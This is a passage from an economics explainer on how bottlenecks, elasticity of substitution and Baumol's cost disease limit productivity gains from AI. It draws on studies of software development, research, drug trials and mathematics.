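Making half of a job infinitely fast only doubles the speed of the whole job, as in the earlier example of an economy that writes articles and constructs buildings. This follows from Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the parts of a program that can run at the same time.

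In general, if a share p of the working time becomes k times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

times as fast. Suppose a team of engineers spends 90% of its time writing code. Writing code ten times as fast makes the team 5.3 times as productive. Another tenfold gain raises that to 9.2 times, and no further gain can raise it above 10. A surge of new discoveries would meet the same kind of limit if the work of turning them into products stayed as slow as before.

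### Infinite productivity in some tasks

Amdahl's law assumes that every step is necessary in a fixed amount, but real firms can vary the proportions. A hospital that is short of nurses can use more monitoring equipment, though it can't do without nurses altogether. Economists measure how easily one task can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, people use about σ% more of it relative to the other. At σ = 0, the proportions are fixed. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. When σ is 1 or more, enough of one task can make up for almost any shortage of another.

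Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much output would rise if some tasks became infinitely productive. In their model, tasks combine according to the rule

Y^(−e) = a₁ × Y₁^(−e) + a₂ × Y₂^(−e) + …, where e = (1 − σ)/σ

Y is total output, Y₁ and Y₂ are the amounts of each task, and a₁ and a₂ are fixed weights. In competitive markets, each term's share of the sum equals that task's share of total costs. Suppose the tasks that become infinitely productive have a combined cost share of s. When σ is below 1, e is positive, so their terms fall to zero and a fraction 1 − s of the sum remains. Solving for Y shows that output rises by a factor of

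(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, and the formula gives the same answer as Amdahl's law for an infinite speed-up.

| Cost share of the infinitely productive tasks | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| One third (cognitive work) | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
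| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 1,000 times |

Software makes up about 2% of US GDP, so at σ = 0.5 an infinite amount of it would make the country only 2% richer. For cognitive work, Jones and Tonetti put labour's share of GDP at two-thirds and assume that AI automates half of it. Infinite productivity in that third of the economy would raise output by 19% at σ = 0.3, their preferred value, and by 50% at σ = 0.5. At σ = 0.75 output would more than triple. At 0.9 it would rise 38-fold, and at 1 it would be infinite.

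With a low σ, most of the gain also comes from the first improvements. At σ = 0.3, doubling productivity in that third of the economy raises output by 14%. Further progress in those tasks, however great, adds at most another five percentage points. On these assumptions, the difference between a good AI system and a superhuman one matters much less than the number of tasks that either can do.

The formula leaves the output of the other tasks unchanged, which is a strong assumption. If AI did all the cognitive work, the people who used to do it could take other jobs. If they all did so and were as productive as the workers already there, the labour in the remaining human tasks would double. By the same rule, output at σ = 0.3 would then rise by 48% instead of 19%. Retraining accountants as electricians and nurses would take years, so the lower figure is a better guide to the short run.

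### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described what happens when some tasks improve year after year and others don't. A string quartet takes four musicians as long to play today as it did two centuries ago, while a factory worker produces many times as much in an hour. Concert halls must still pay musicians enough to keep them from taking other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

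The cost disease also slows growth. Imagine an economy in which half of working time goes into manufacturing, where productivity grows by 5% a year, and half into services, where it doesn't grow at all. If people want goods and services in fixed proportion, workers move from factories to services. Total output grows by 2.4% in the first year, 0.9% in the thirtieth and 0.2% in the sixtieth. Manufacturing productivity still grows by 5% a year, but manufacturing becomes too small a part of the economy for that to add much to total output.

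Computers are a useful test because few products have improved so quickly. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have bought so much more of it that computers' share of income rose. Jones and Tonetti report that this share in US private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%. Firms use far more computing than they once did but spend a smaller share of their income on it, as one would expect if σ is below 1.

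The figures don't give a precise value for σ, because falling prices reduce the share while new uses for computers increase it. In the late 1990s the new uses had the larger effect, even though prices were falling fast. A few years of rising spending on AI would therefore be weak evidence against the cost disease.

### From savings on tasks to national productivity

For small improvements, σ hardly matters. In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed that a small productivity gain in one activity raises the productivity of the whole economy by the size of the gain times the activity's share of GDP. (For activities that sell to other firms, the weight is total sales divided by GDP.) If a task that makes up 3% of GDP becomes 10% cheaper, productivity rises by 0.3%. Moving resources between tasks adds almost nothing, because firms that minimise costs have already spread their spending so that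 an extra dollar earns the same everywhere.

Hulten's theorem becomes less accurate as the improvements get larger. If productivity doubles in a third of the economy, compounding his rule gives a gain of 26%. The true gain is 20% if σ is 0.5 and 14% if it is 0.3, because the improving tasks make up a shrinking share of total costs.

The best-known low estimate of AI's effect relies on Hulten's theorem. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each. He obtains both numbers in steps:

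- AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value. This comes from ratings of how much language models could speed up each task in each occupation.
- Firms will find it worthwhile to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. The 23% comes from research by Maja Svanberg and colleagues on computer vision, which compared the cost of building such systems with the wages they would save.
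- AI saves 27% of the labour costs of these tasks, the average of a 40% saving in a writing experiment and a 14% gain in customer support.
- Labour accounts for a little over half of the cost of the tasks, so their total cost falls by about 14%.

*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* multiplies 4.6% by 14% to get its upper estimate, a rise in the level of TFP of no more than 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the early experiments tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn and check. He lowers the total to about 0.5% to allow for harder tasks.

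This result is low because Acemoglu expects AI to affect few tasks and to save a moderate amount on each. Bottlenecks play almost no part in it, so someone who rejects his inputs can still believe that slow tasks will limit growth. The inputs now look dated, because the 23% refers to a different kind of AI from today's language models and the 27% comes from experiments with early chatbots. Anthropic's modest scenario for 2030, described earlier, has a similar share of tasks, 4%, but a larger gain on each.

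Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put their own values into Acemoglu's formula and get about 0.7 percentage points a year, ten times his figure. They dispute his reading of the evidence on each component: how many tasks AI can affect, how many of those are profitable to automate, and how much automating them saves. Because the formula multiplies these components, moderate differences in each are enough to produce a tenfold gap. For example, if AI could affect half of all tasks, firms used it for half of those, and total costs fell by 28%, TFP would rise by 7% over the decade.

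Aghion and Bunel also estimate, without using the formula, that growth should rise by 0.8–1.3 points a year if AI does for productivity what earlier technological revolutions did. This method avoids guesses about individual tasks, but it depends on AI resembling its most successful predecessors. The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?* traces the gains through the links between industries and estimates 0.25–0.6 points of TFP growth a year. Goldman Sachs predicted that AI would raise world GDP by 7% over ten years. Walsh's *A new look at the economics of AI* contrasts this forecast with Acemoglu's.

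All these figures are small compared with the growth rates of 10% and more that some AI developers expect. One reason is that Acemoglu's formula covers only some of the ways AI could raise output. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out the four channels in his own framework. His estimate covers two of them, automating tasks that people now do and helping workers with the tasks they keep. It omits better performance in tasks that machines already do, and entirely new tasks and products. It also omits faster research, so the 0.66% figure doesn't show whether AI will speed up science.

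### How easily tasks replace one another

For large improvements, the gain depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured well across a whole economy's tasks. Economists have many estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, and Jones and Tonetti treat these as an upper limit on σ. When machines become cheaper, firms use more of them in tasks that are already automated and also automate additional tasks. The estimates include both responses, whereas σ covers only the first.

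Published estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour average about 0.9. In 2022 Sebastian Gechert and colleagues examined more than 3,000 of them and concluded that the average was inflated, partly by publication bias. Researchers tend to discard estimates that chance has pushed below zero, because a negative elasticity makes no economic sense. They have no equally obvious reason to discard estimates that chance has pushed too high, so the published average rises. Gechert's team also found that comparisons between countries and some common statistical shortcuts inflate the estimates. After correcting for these problems, they put the average at 0.3.

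This correction matters because infinite productivity in a third of the economy would make output 38 times as large at σ = 0.9 but only 19% larger at σ = 0.3. More recent estimates are mostly between these values. Young (2025) obtained about 0.4–0.5 from data on US industries, and Oberfield and Raval (2021) obtained 0.5–0.7. At 0.7, the same improvement would make output 2.6 times as large. The evidence for a value below 1 is fairly strong, but the values that remain plausible imply very different gains in output.

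A more basic objection is that these estimates come from small changes, such as wages rising by a few per cent relative to the price of machines. In the short run a firm has to fit a cheaper input into its existing way of working, but over time it can reorganise around it. More computing power would not have replaced the assistants in a bookshop, but cheap computing and communication let online retailers sell books without a shop. If thinking became almost free, firms might likewise find ways to avoid the tasks that now hold them back, and past estimates of σ would understate the gains.

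Jones and Tonetti's model allows for this kind of change. They define tasks broadly, such as tilling the soil, and treat hand tools, an ox-drawn plough and a satellite-guided tractor as different procedures for the same task. On this definition, reorganisation increases s, the share of tasks that machines can do, while σ stays low. Expecting firms to reorganise is therefore a reason to doubt that s will stay at a third, but not a reason to doubt the measured values of σ. By the formula, raising s from a third to 90% at σ = 0.3 increases the gain from 19% to 168%.

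The history of computers suggests that reorganising work does not remove bottlenecks quickly. Computing became millions of times cheaper, and firms had half a century to rebuild their work around it, yet its share of income is lower than in the late 1990s. But older computers could do only tasks that programmers could spell out step by step. AI can already do many tasks that nobody knows how to program directly, so firms may have more ways to reorganise around it.

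### Evidence from software development

Programmers took up AI earlier and more heavily than most workers, and their work leaves detailed records at several stages. A programmer saves a set of changes as a commit, then submits one or more commits in a pull request for colleagues to review and add to the shared code. A release is a packaged version that others can install.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured output at each stage for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They identified when each developer adopted an AI tool, partly from Microsoft's internal data. They compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, since people in the same year might have been using AI without leaving a trace. The table shows the sum of the effects of autocomplete, agents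 that a developer supervises, and agents that work alone.

| Measure of output | With AI, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers wrote far more code but released only 30% more software. The gain shrank from stage to stage, as one would expect if people still had to review, combine and test the code at their old speed. Demirer and colleagues fitted a model of these stages to the data for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code, and found that a σ of 0.25 matched the results best. With their fitted values, even an infinite supply of code would raise releases by less than 10% if nothing else in the process changed.

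Supervised agents, however, raised releases by 20%, and they raised commits and pull requests by much more than the fitted model predicted from extra code alone. Demirer and colleagues infer that agents also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for reviewers, and that the bottleneck is therefore moving closer to the finished product. One such agent, Claude Code, raised commits by much more after a better underlying model came out in November 2025. The 30% estimate therefore applies to tools from 2025 and earlier.

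Because developers chose when to adopt AI, some of the increase may come from developers who adopted it just as they got busier. Demirer and colleagues tested for this with two tools that don't use AI. Developers who started paying for GitHub Pro showed no lasting increase in commits, while commits rose 23% among those who adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs on any computer. Commits rose 109% among those who adopted supervised AI agents, so busy periods can explain only a small part of that increase.

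The figure for releases is less certain than the one for commits. Most developers in the sample had published no release in the weeks before adoption, so the researchers had to leave them out. Releases rose 20% when all agents were pooled, but they rose 29% for Claude Code and almost not at all for two other agents. A count of releases also doesn't measure how much each one contains. A team that keeps publishing a new version every month, but puts twice as many features in each, has doubled its output without changing its release count. Some of the apparent bottleneck may therefore come from counting releases rather than what they contain.

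App stores provide a partial check. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the spring of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026, and new extensions for the Chrome browser more than doubled from their 2023 level. But the total use of each month's new apps during their first three months didn't rise in any of the stores for which Demirer and colleagues had usage data. The share of new iPhone apps that attracted fewer than ten ratings in their first three months rose from 79% to 86%. Either the extra apps are poor, or people have no more time and attention for new apps. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and they exclude the software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit may be.

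*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between AI's share of new code and the increase in total output. It estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but that this has increased code contributions by only 3.6%. The figures cover an earlier period, and some of the AI's code probably replaced code that people would otherwise have written.

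A second large study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), analysed records for 802 developers at a single software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests per person within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09, but that increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. After comparing each developer with their own earlier output and removing changes common to all developers in the same month, the study found that AI multiplied monthly pull requests per developer by 1.46.

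This design compares each person's output before and after adopting AI, so differences in ability between early and late adopters don't distort the result. It can't fully separate AI's effect from that of motivation, because developers chose when and how much to use the tools. Estimates of the average effect of adoption ranged from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and had many new projects, where the gains were largest. In code repositories created before 2022, the gain was about 12% and not statistically significant. He and his colleagues therefore regard their results as an upper limit for the industry.

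A pull request is an intermediate product, so the company's 2.09-fold rise in pull requests isn't evidence against the smaller rise in releases on GitHub. He and his colleagues had no data on sales or on how much customers used the extra features. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, which suggests that developers weren't simply splitting their work to meet the target.

The study is most informative about what a company does when it reaches a bottleneck. Pull requests tripled while the number of human reviewers rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. Managers responded by handing much of the checking to AI. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also became less thorough, and the share of pull requests they commented on fell from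 39% to 21%.

Past estimates of σ may miss reorganisations like this one, which took less than a year. Its benefit depends on whether automated review finds mistakes as well as people do. The share of changes that developers had to undo didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But that measure would miss faults that take longer to appear, and code that becomes harder to maintain because fewer people have read it.

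## How far AI can speed up research

A laboratory can hand some slow steps to AI, as the software company did with code review, but AI can't speed up a cell culture that takes two weeks to grow. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei suggests asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and on what timescale. He calls this the "marginal returns to intelligence", and gives the analogy of an air force that gains little from more pilots when it is short of planes.

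Amodei lists five things that limit even a very intelligent researcher. Experiments on cells, animals and hardware take time, and often have to be done in sequence. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where theorists have many ideas and too few accelerator results to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. Laws, habits and ethical rules restrict what anyone can do to people. The fifth limit, the laws of physics, is absolute, but he expects very intelligent researchers to find ways around many of the others over time.

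His forecast assumes millions of AI copies, each more capable than a Nobel laureate in most fields and 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that they could make 50–100 years of progress in biology in 5–10 years. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as gene editing or a better microscope. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

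In support, Amodei observes that the same few researchers often make these discoveries, that many began as cheap side projects, and that some could have come much earlier. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because missed opportunities are easy to spot once someone has shown that an idea works, and nobody counts the equally plausible ideas that would have failed. Successful researchers also attract more money and better students, so their later successes don't depend on talent alone.

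Amodei is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because experiments take time and researchers need several rounds of them. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objects, in *dario amodei machines of loving grace*, that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay close to the level of the best humans. Amodei answers in a footnote that AI will probably help build better AI, but that diminishing returns to intelligence will make this matter less than people imagine.

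### A model of research tasks

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, turns Amodei's question into a model. He is the economist who proposed the burden of knowledge. He treats research as a set of tasks, from choosing a question to running experiments and writing up the results. AI's effect depends on the share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back the whole project. In the model,

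progress per year = c × Z^φ × (average of r^θ over all tasks)^(1/θ)

where Z is the outcome that researchers want to improve, such as survival from a particular cancer, and r is the amount of work done on each task. The exponent φ again measures how past progress affects further progress. Bottleneck strength is θ, which equals (σ − 1)/σ, so θ = −1 means σ = 0.5. Progress then depends on the harmonic mean of the tasks, as in Amdahl's law, so perfecting some of them brings only a limited gain. As Jones (2026), in *AI in Research & Development*, put it in a talk, "Bottlenecks kill infinities."

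A laboratory in the model divides a fixed budget between people and machines to make the fastest progress. Machines here include all equipment, not just AI. If they account for a share s of spending and become infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, progress speeds up by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ))

Pay makes up about two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, so Jones sets s at one third. With σ = 0.5, infinitely good machines would speed up progress by a factor of 2.25.

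The formula for the whole economy in the previous section gave only 1.5 for the same values, because it left the output of the other tasks unchanged. Here, the laboratory no longer has to spend a third of its budget on machines, so it can hire 1.5 times as many researchers, which raises the result to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Jones assumes that researchers' wages stay the same, because research is only about 3% of the economy. That is reasonable if one laboratory is hiring, but not if all laboratories are hiring at once, since training scientists takes years. Until new scientists are available, 1.5 is the better estimate.

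A third of spending is also a generous estimate of AI's share, because that third includes buildings, materials, microscopes and particle accelerators. If AI covers half of the tasks behind that spending, infinite productivity in those tasks makes progress only 1.44 times as fast.

As in the wider economy, most of the possible gain comes from the first improvements. Improving all machines a hundredfold already makes progress 2.04 times as fast.

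### Why breadth beats brilliance

AI can also take over tasks that people do now. In his examples, Jones assumes machines already do half of all research tasks. Since they receive only a third of the spending, they must do those tasks for about a quarter of what people would cost. The table shows how much faster progress becomes at σ = 0.5 when machines take over more tasks, become more productive, or both.

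| Share of today's human tasks that machines take over | Machines as productive as now | 10 times as productive | 100 times | Infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 80% | 1.9 | 9.6 | 27 | 56 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |

Research speeds up slightly more if machines take over 80% of human tasks and become ten times as productive as they are today than if they take over half of those tasks and become infinitely productive. Once a task costs almost nothing, reducing its cost further frees almost no money for other tasks, while automating another human task removes part of the remaining cost.

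Jones defines transformative AI as AI that speeds up progress tenfold. At σ = 0.5, even infinitely productive machines can't achieve this until they take over about 53% of today's human research tasks.

That threshold is probably too low for laboratory science, because the last column assumes that telescopes and buildings become infinitely productive too. If half of all non-labour spending instead stays as productive as it is now, infinitely good AI that takes over 90% of human tasks makes progress about 18 times as fast, rather than 225 times. A tenfold speed-up then requires AI to take over 78% of human tasks.

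Amodei and Jones therefore disagree more about the share of research AI can do than about intelligence. Amodei imagines a virtual biologist that designs experiments and directs robots or human assistants to carry them out. But if a person still has to handle the samples, that part of the experiment remains a human task, even when AI gives the instructions.

Reliability also affects which tasks a laboratory can hand over. Jones points out that a score of 98% is excellent in an exam, where each correct answer adds to the total, but may not be good enough for a rocket. If a project has 100 essential steps and AI gets each one right 98% of the time, the project succeeds only 13% of the time unless someone catches the mistakes. Finding them becomes a new task for people or other AI systems.

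### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The value σ = 0.5 comes from a 2019 study of scientific and inventive teams by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones. They compared citations to a team's papers or patents with citations to its members' other work. Suppose one scientist's papers usually receive 10 citations and another's 40. If their abilities averaged out, a joint paper would receive 25. At θ = −1 it would receive 16, because the weaker member counts for more. Ahmadpoor and Jones analysed hundreds of fields separately and found θ below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field.

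This result may not apply to machines. The study measures how well one researcher makes up for another, whereas the model depends on how well one task makes up for another. Scientists also choose their collaborators, and they differ from each other in ability far less than a person differs from a computer. Jones acknowledges that the study varied people and not machines, but argues that the same principles apply.

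Jones also offers a test based on machines. Inverting the matrix for one large statistical analysis would take him a lifetime by hand, and his computer does it in a minute, but economics has not sped up by anything close to that much. Microscopes and telescopes likewise improved human sight enormously without removing the other obstacles in biology and astronomy. These examples are good evidence that a huge gain in a narrow task isn't enough to speed up a whole field by a similar amount. They provide little evidence about the exact value of σ, partly because, as Jones concedes, progress in economics is hard to measure.

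Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023) estimate σ between research equipment and research labour more directly in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*. They measure output by US patent applications from 1968 to 2019 and find a σ of 0.7–0.8. At σ = 0.75, infinitely good machines would make research ten times as fast after taking over only 16% of human tasks, compared with 53% at 0.5 and 70% at 0.3. But estimates for equipment and labour probably include the effect of machines taking over new tasks, which is why Jones and Tonetti treat them as upper limits. A σ of 0.5 is therefore plausible, but the range around it is wide enough to change the conclusion.

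Researchers also disagree about which input is scarce. *The Role of R&D Factors in Economic Growth* attributes at least 77% of the growth in ideas since the early 1960s to inputs other than labour, which grew much faster than the research workforce. If research needs both people and equipment, this suggests that a shortage of people increasingly limits it, and that AI researchers would be very valuable. Growiec and colleagues conclude instead that research capital has become scarce. In that case, a lack of laboratory equipment would soon limit what a large supply of AI researchers could do.

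### From faster research to a richer economy

Bottlenecks limit research and then, through Baumol's cost disease, limit the economy too. Jones calls this a "double bottleneck".

Suppose AI makes research ten times as fast for half of the economy by value, raising productivity growth there from 1% to 10% a year, while growth in the other half stays at 1%. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between the two halves is 0.5 and workers can move freely, productivity in the whole economy grows by 5.4% in the first year, 2.9% in the thirtieth and 1.6% in the sixtieth, even though research in the fast half never slows down.

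Jones sees a similar problem in health. People depend on many organs, so curing one disease still leaves them exposed to others. By the usual estimates, eliminating cancer would add only about three years to average life expectancy, because most of the people saved are old and would soon face heart disease or dementia.

He thinks a speed-up well short of tenfold would still matter. If productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, about 1.44 times as fast, living standards in 150 years would be nearly 50 times today's instead of about 15 times. But his multiples describe only the initial jump in the rate of progress. He accepts the evidence that progress gets harder as technology advances. With returns to research of one third, a single 1.44-fold improvement in research productivity would eventually raise the level of technology by only 13%. To keep growth at 2.6% for 150 years, AI would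 have to keep making research more productive.

### Drug development

Developing new drugs is a hard test for AI because the speed of the last and most expensive steps depends on how quickly patients' bodies respond. The clinical figures below are from an analysis by the American trade association BIO of trials between 2011 and 2020.

| Stage | Average length | Candidates that move on |
|---|---|---|
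| Discovery and animal tests | about 5.5 years | – |
| Phase 1: safety and dose | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2: first real evidence of benefit | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3: large comparison with existing treatment or placebo | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% |

AI can most easily shorten the first stage of drug development, in which chemists choose a target in the body and design a molecule to act on it. Even if that stage took no time, developing the average drug would still take 10.5 years instead of 16, which is only 1.5 times as fast.

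Raising the success rate of drug candidates could matter more than shortening trials. Of the drugs that enter phase 1, 7.9% reach the market. If AI doubled the success rate in phase 2, the same number of candidates would produce twice as many approved drugs, even if trials took just as long.

AlphaFold shows why solving one step of research doesn't automatically speed up the whole process. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Finding the shape of a single protein used to take months or years of laboratory work, and Google DeepMind has now released predictions for more than 200 million. Knowing a protein's shape helps chemists design a molecule that fits it, but they still have to find out whether blocking the protein will help a patient and whether the molecule will damage the liver. Many drugs fail in phase 2 trials because patients don't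 get better even though the drug acts on its intended target.

Jones says biologists regard AlphaFold as a huge achievement but don't expect a tenfold improvement in the discovery of cancer drugs. In his model, if finding protein shapes made up 2% of the cost of developing drugs, doing it instantly and for free would make progress about 4% faster. Amodei instead sees AlphaFold as a proof of principle that AI can solve a biological problem that had resisted decades of human effort. Both views are fair, but Amodei's forecast needs AI to do for most of the other steps what AlphaFold did for finding protein shapes.

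AI-discovered drugs have so far done better than usual in phase 1 trials. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted 24 that had completed phase 1 by the end of 2023, of which 21 (88%) had succeeded, compared with 52% across the industry. This suggests that AI is good at designing safe, drug-like molecules. Four of ten had succeeded in phase 2, but this is too small a sample to show an improvement. With the ordinary success rate of 29%, four or more of ten would succeed by chance about a third of the time.

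Results from 2025 were mixed. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a target for a lung-scarring disease and to design a drug for it, rentosertib. It announced the candidate in 2021 after about 18 months of work, and published phase 2 results in 2025. Over 12 weeks, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres in the group on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group. The trial had only 71 patients in four groups, and its main purpose was to test safety, so a larger trial might not show the same benefit. The same year, another company, Recursion, abandoned a drug for a brain blood-vessel disease after longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit.

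The most advanced success is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, which Takeda reported in December 2025 had met its goals in two phase 3 trials. It is a less pure example of AI design, because its designers combined machine learning with heavy use of simulations of how molecules bind. The phase 3 programme took about two years, regardless of how the molecule was designed.

### Mathematics

Mathematics has almost none of these delays, because researchers can do nearly all their work by thinking, writing and computing. Jones names pure mathematics and software design as fields where a superintelligence could multiply progress enormously. If AI eliminated 95% of the cost of mathematical research, his formula would give a 400-fold speed-up at σ = 0.5.

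Checking can still be slow. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres. Referees worked on it for about four years and could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project, finished in 2014, to rewrite the proof so that a computer could check every logical step. If AI produced proofs for free but people still did all the checking, and checking had been 20% of the cost, the speed-up would be 25-fold instead of 400-fold.

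AI can remove much of this bottleneck by writing proofs in a formal language such as Lean, where a small, trusted program verifies each step. DeepMind's AlphaProof did this for problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended, but this is usually far quicker than checking the whole proof. Whether a proof is formal matters for the results claimed in 2026, such as OpenAI's claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, because a proof in ordinary mathematical prose is unconfirmed until experts or a proof checker have verified it.

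Faster mathematics would also reach the economy slowly. A proof about the Navier–Stokes equations would settle how their solutions behave in principle, but engineers already design aircraft with approximate solutions, and a proof by itself wouldn't make a wing cheaper to build. Mathematics is the best case for AI-driven research because it doesn't depend on experiments, which also makes it a poor guide to how much AI can speed up research that does.

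### Can AI shorten the wait?

Amodei expects clinical trials to become much faster, and thinks a drug could go through the whole process in about a year. That would allow several rounds of trial and improvement within a decade. At today's average of 10.5 years, a decade isn't long enough for one round. His forecast for medicine therefore depends heavily on cutting most of that time.

Amodei mainly argues that trials are slow because most drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to one over the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with three times the benefit needs about a ninth as many patients. Regulators also move faster when the benefit is obvious. He cites the mRNA vaccines for COVID-19, which he says were approved in nine months.

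The vaccines could be tested quickly because they had a large effect and, unusually, because the virus was spreading so fast. In Pfizer's trial, 170 cases appeared among about 44,000 volunteers within a few months, 162 of them in the placebo group. A drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease could be equally effective and still need years of testing, because healthy volunteers develop the disease slowly.

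Running more trials in parallel would produce more drugs, but each would take just as long. If companies started trials of 1,000 candidates today instead of 100, they could expect about 79 approved drugs instead of 8. They would also need ten times as many patients, and they couldn't use the results of the first trials to design the others. Jones's model, like the idea production function, includes no waiting time, so doubling the budget in the model immediately doubles the rate of progress.

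Automated laboratories, where robots prepare samples and run experiments day and night, would help earlier in the process. They would turn human tasks into machine tasks, the kind of change that matters most in Jones's model. They would also remove the gaps between experiments, though the cells would still take about a day to divide.

A computer simulation that predicted how a drug would affect a patient could remove the wait for trial results. AlphaFold did something similar for protein shapes, but it learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had already worked out. No comparable collection exists for how new drugs affect the whole human body, and much of the missing data would have to come from the slow trials that simulation is meant to replace.

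A more modest possibility is a biomarker, a measurement that predicts a later outcome, like the imagined blood test for five-year survival. Amodei hopes for a reliable biomarker of ageing. Biomarkers have misled doctors before. In the 1980s, many heart-attack survivors took drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats predicted sudden death. A large trial later found that two of the drugs more than doubled the death rate. AI may find better biomarkers, but researchers would still have to follow patients for years to establish that changing a biomarker lengthens life.

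## Growth when the limiting tasks are automated in turn

Few bottlenecks last forever, though some, such as clinical trials, may stay slow for decades. Farm workers once threshed grain by hand, and one combine harvester now does the work of dozens of them. The earlier calculation, which assumed infinite productivity in a third of the economy, gave a one-off rise in output because it kept the set of automated tasks fixed. If machines keep taking over more tasks, output rises again each time, and together these rises can produce steady growth.

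Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed how in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In the simplest version of their model, neither people nor machines get better at any given task. Instead, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. As long as investment keeps up, output per worker grows in the long run at

growth rate = fraction taken over each year / (1 − σ)

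If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year and σ is 0.5, output per worker grows by 2% a year indefinitely. Every 69 years, the number of human tasks halves and output per worker quadruples. Output per worker doubles once because each remaining task has twice as many workers, and again because half as many tasks limit output.

Automation that follows this pattern doesn't make growth speed up, even when machines do nearly everything. Capital's share of income doesn't have to approach 100% either, as Aghion and his co-authors point out in a passage quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation. Machines do more tasks, but the tasks they already do become cheap, and these two effects on capital's share can cancel out.

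This fits the steady US growth of the past 150 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that many inventions of that period also automated parts of research, yet growth didn't speed up. Perhaps the economy needed all those inventions just to keep growing at 2%. If so, to raise the growth rate, AI would have to take over tasks faster than earlier machines did, or take over all tasks.

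### When machines can do everything

The diminishing returns to capital described earlier last only as long as some tasks need people. The table shows total output for a hypothetical economy with 100 workers and a σ of 0.5, where one machine is as productive as one worker at any task it can do.

| Number of machines | Machines can do half of all tasks | 90% of tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
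| 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 364 | 1,099 | 1,100 |
| 10,000 | 396 | 5,525 | 10,100 |
| 100,000 | 400 | 9,251 | 100,100 |
| No limit | 400 | 10,000 | No limit |

Whether machines can do 90% of tasks or all of them hardly affects output when there are 1,000 machines, but it makes an elevenfold difference when there are 100,000. If people are essential for even a tenth of the tasks, output can't exceed 10,000, however many machines there are. If machines can do everything, output is nearly proportional to capital, which is the AK model described earlier.

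Growth in such an economy depends on how fast it can build machines:

growth rate = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

A fully automated economy grows by only 3% a year if it invests 20% of its output, its capital is worth 2.5 years of output and 5% of that capital wears out each year. Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee fast growth. But if machines become twice as productive, growth rises to 11%, and another doubling raises it to 27%. If machines also do the research that improves them, growth can explode.

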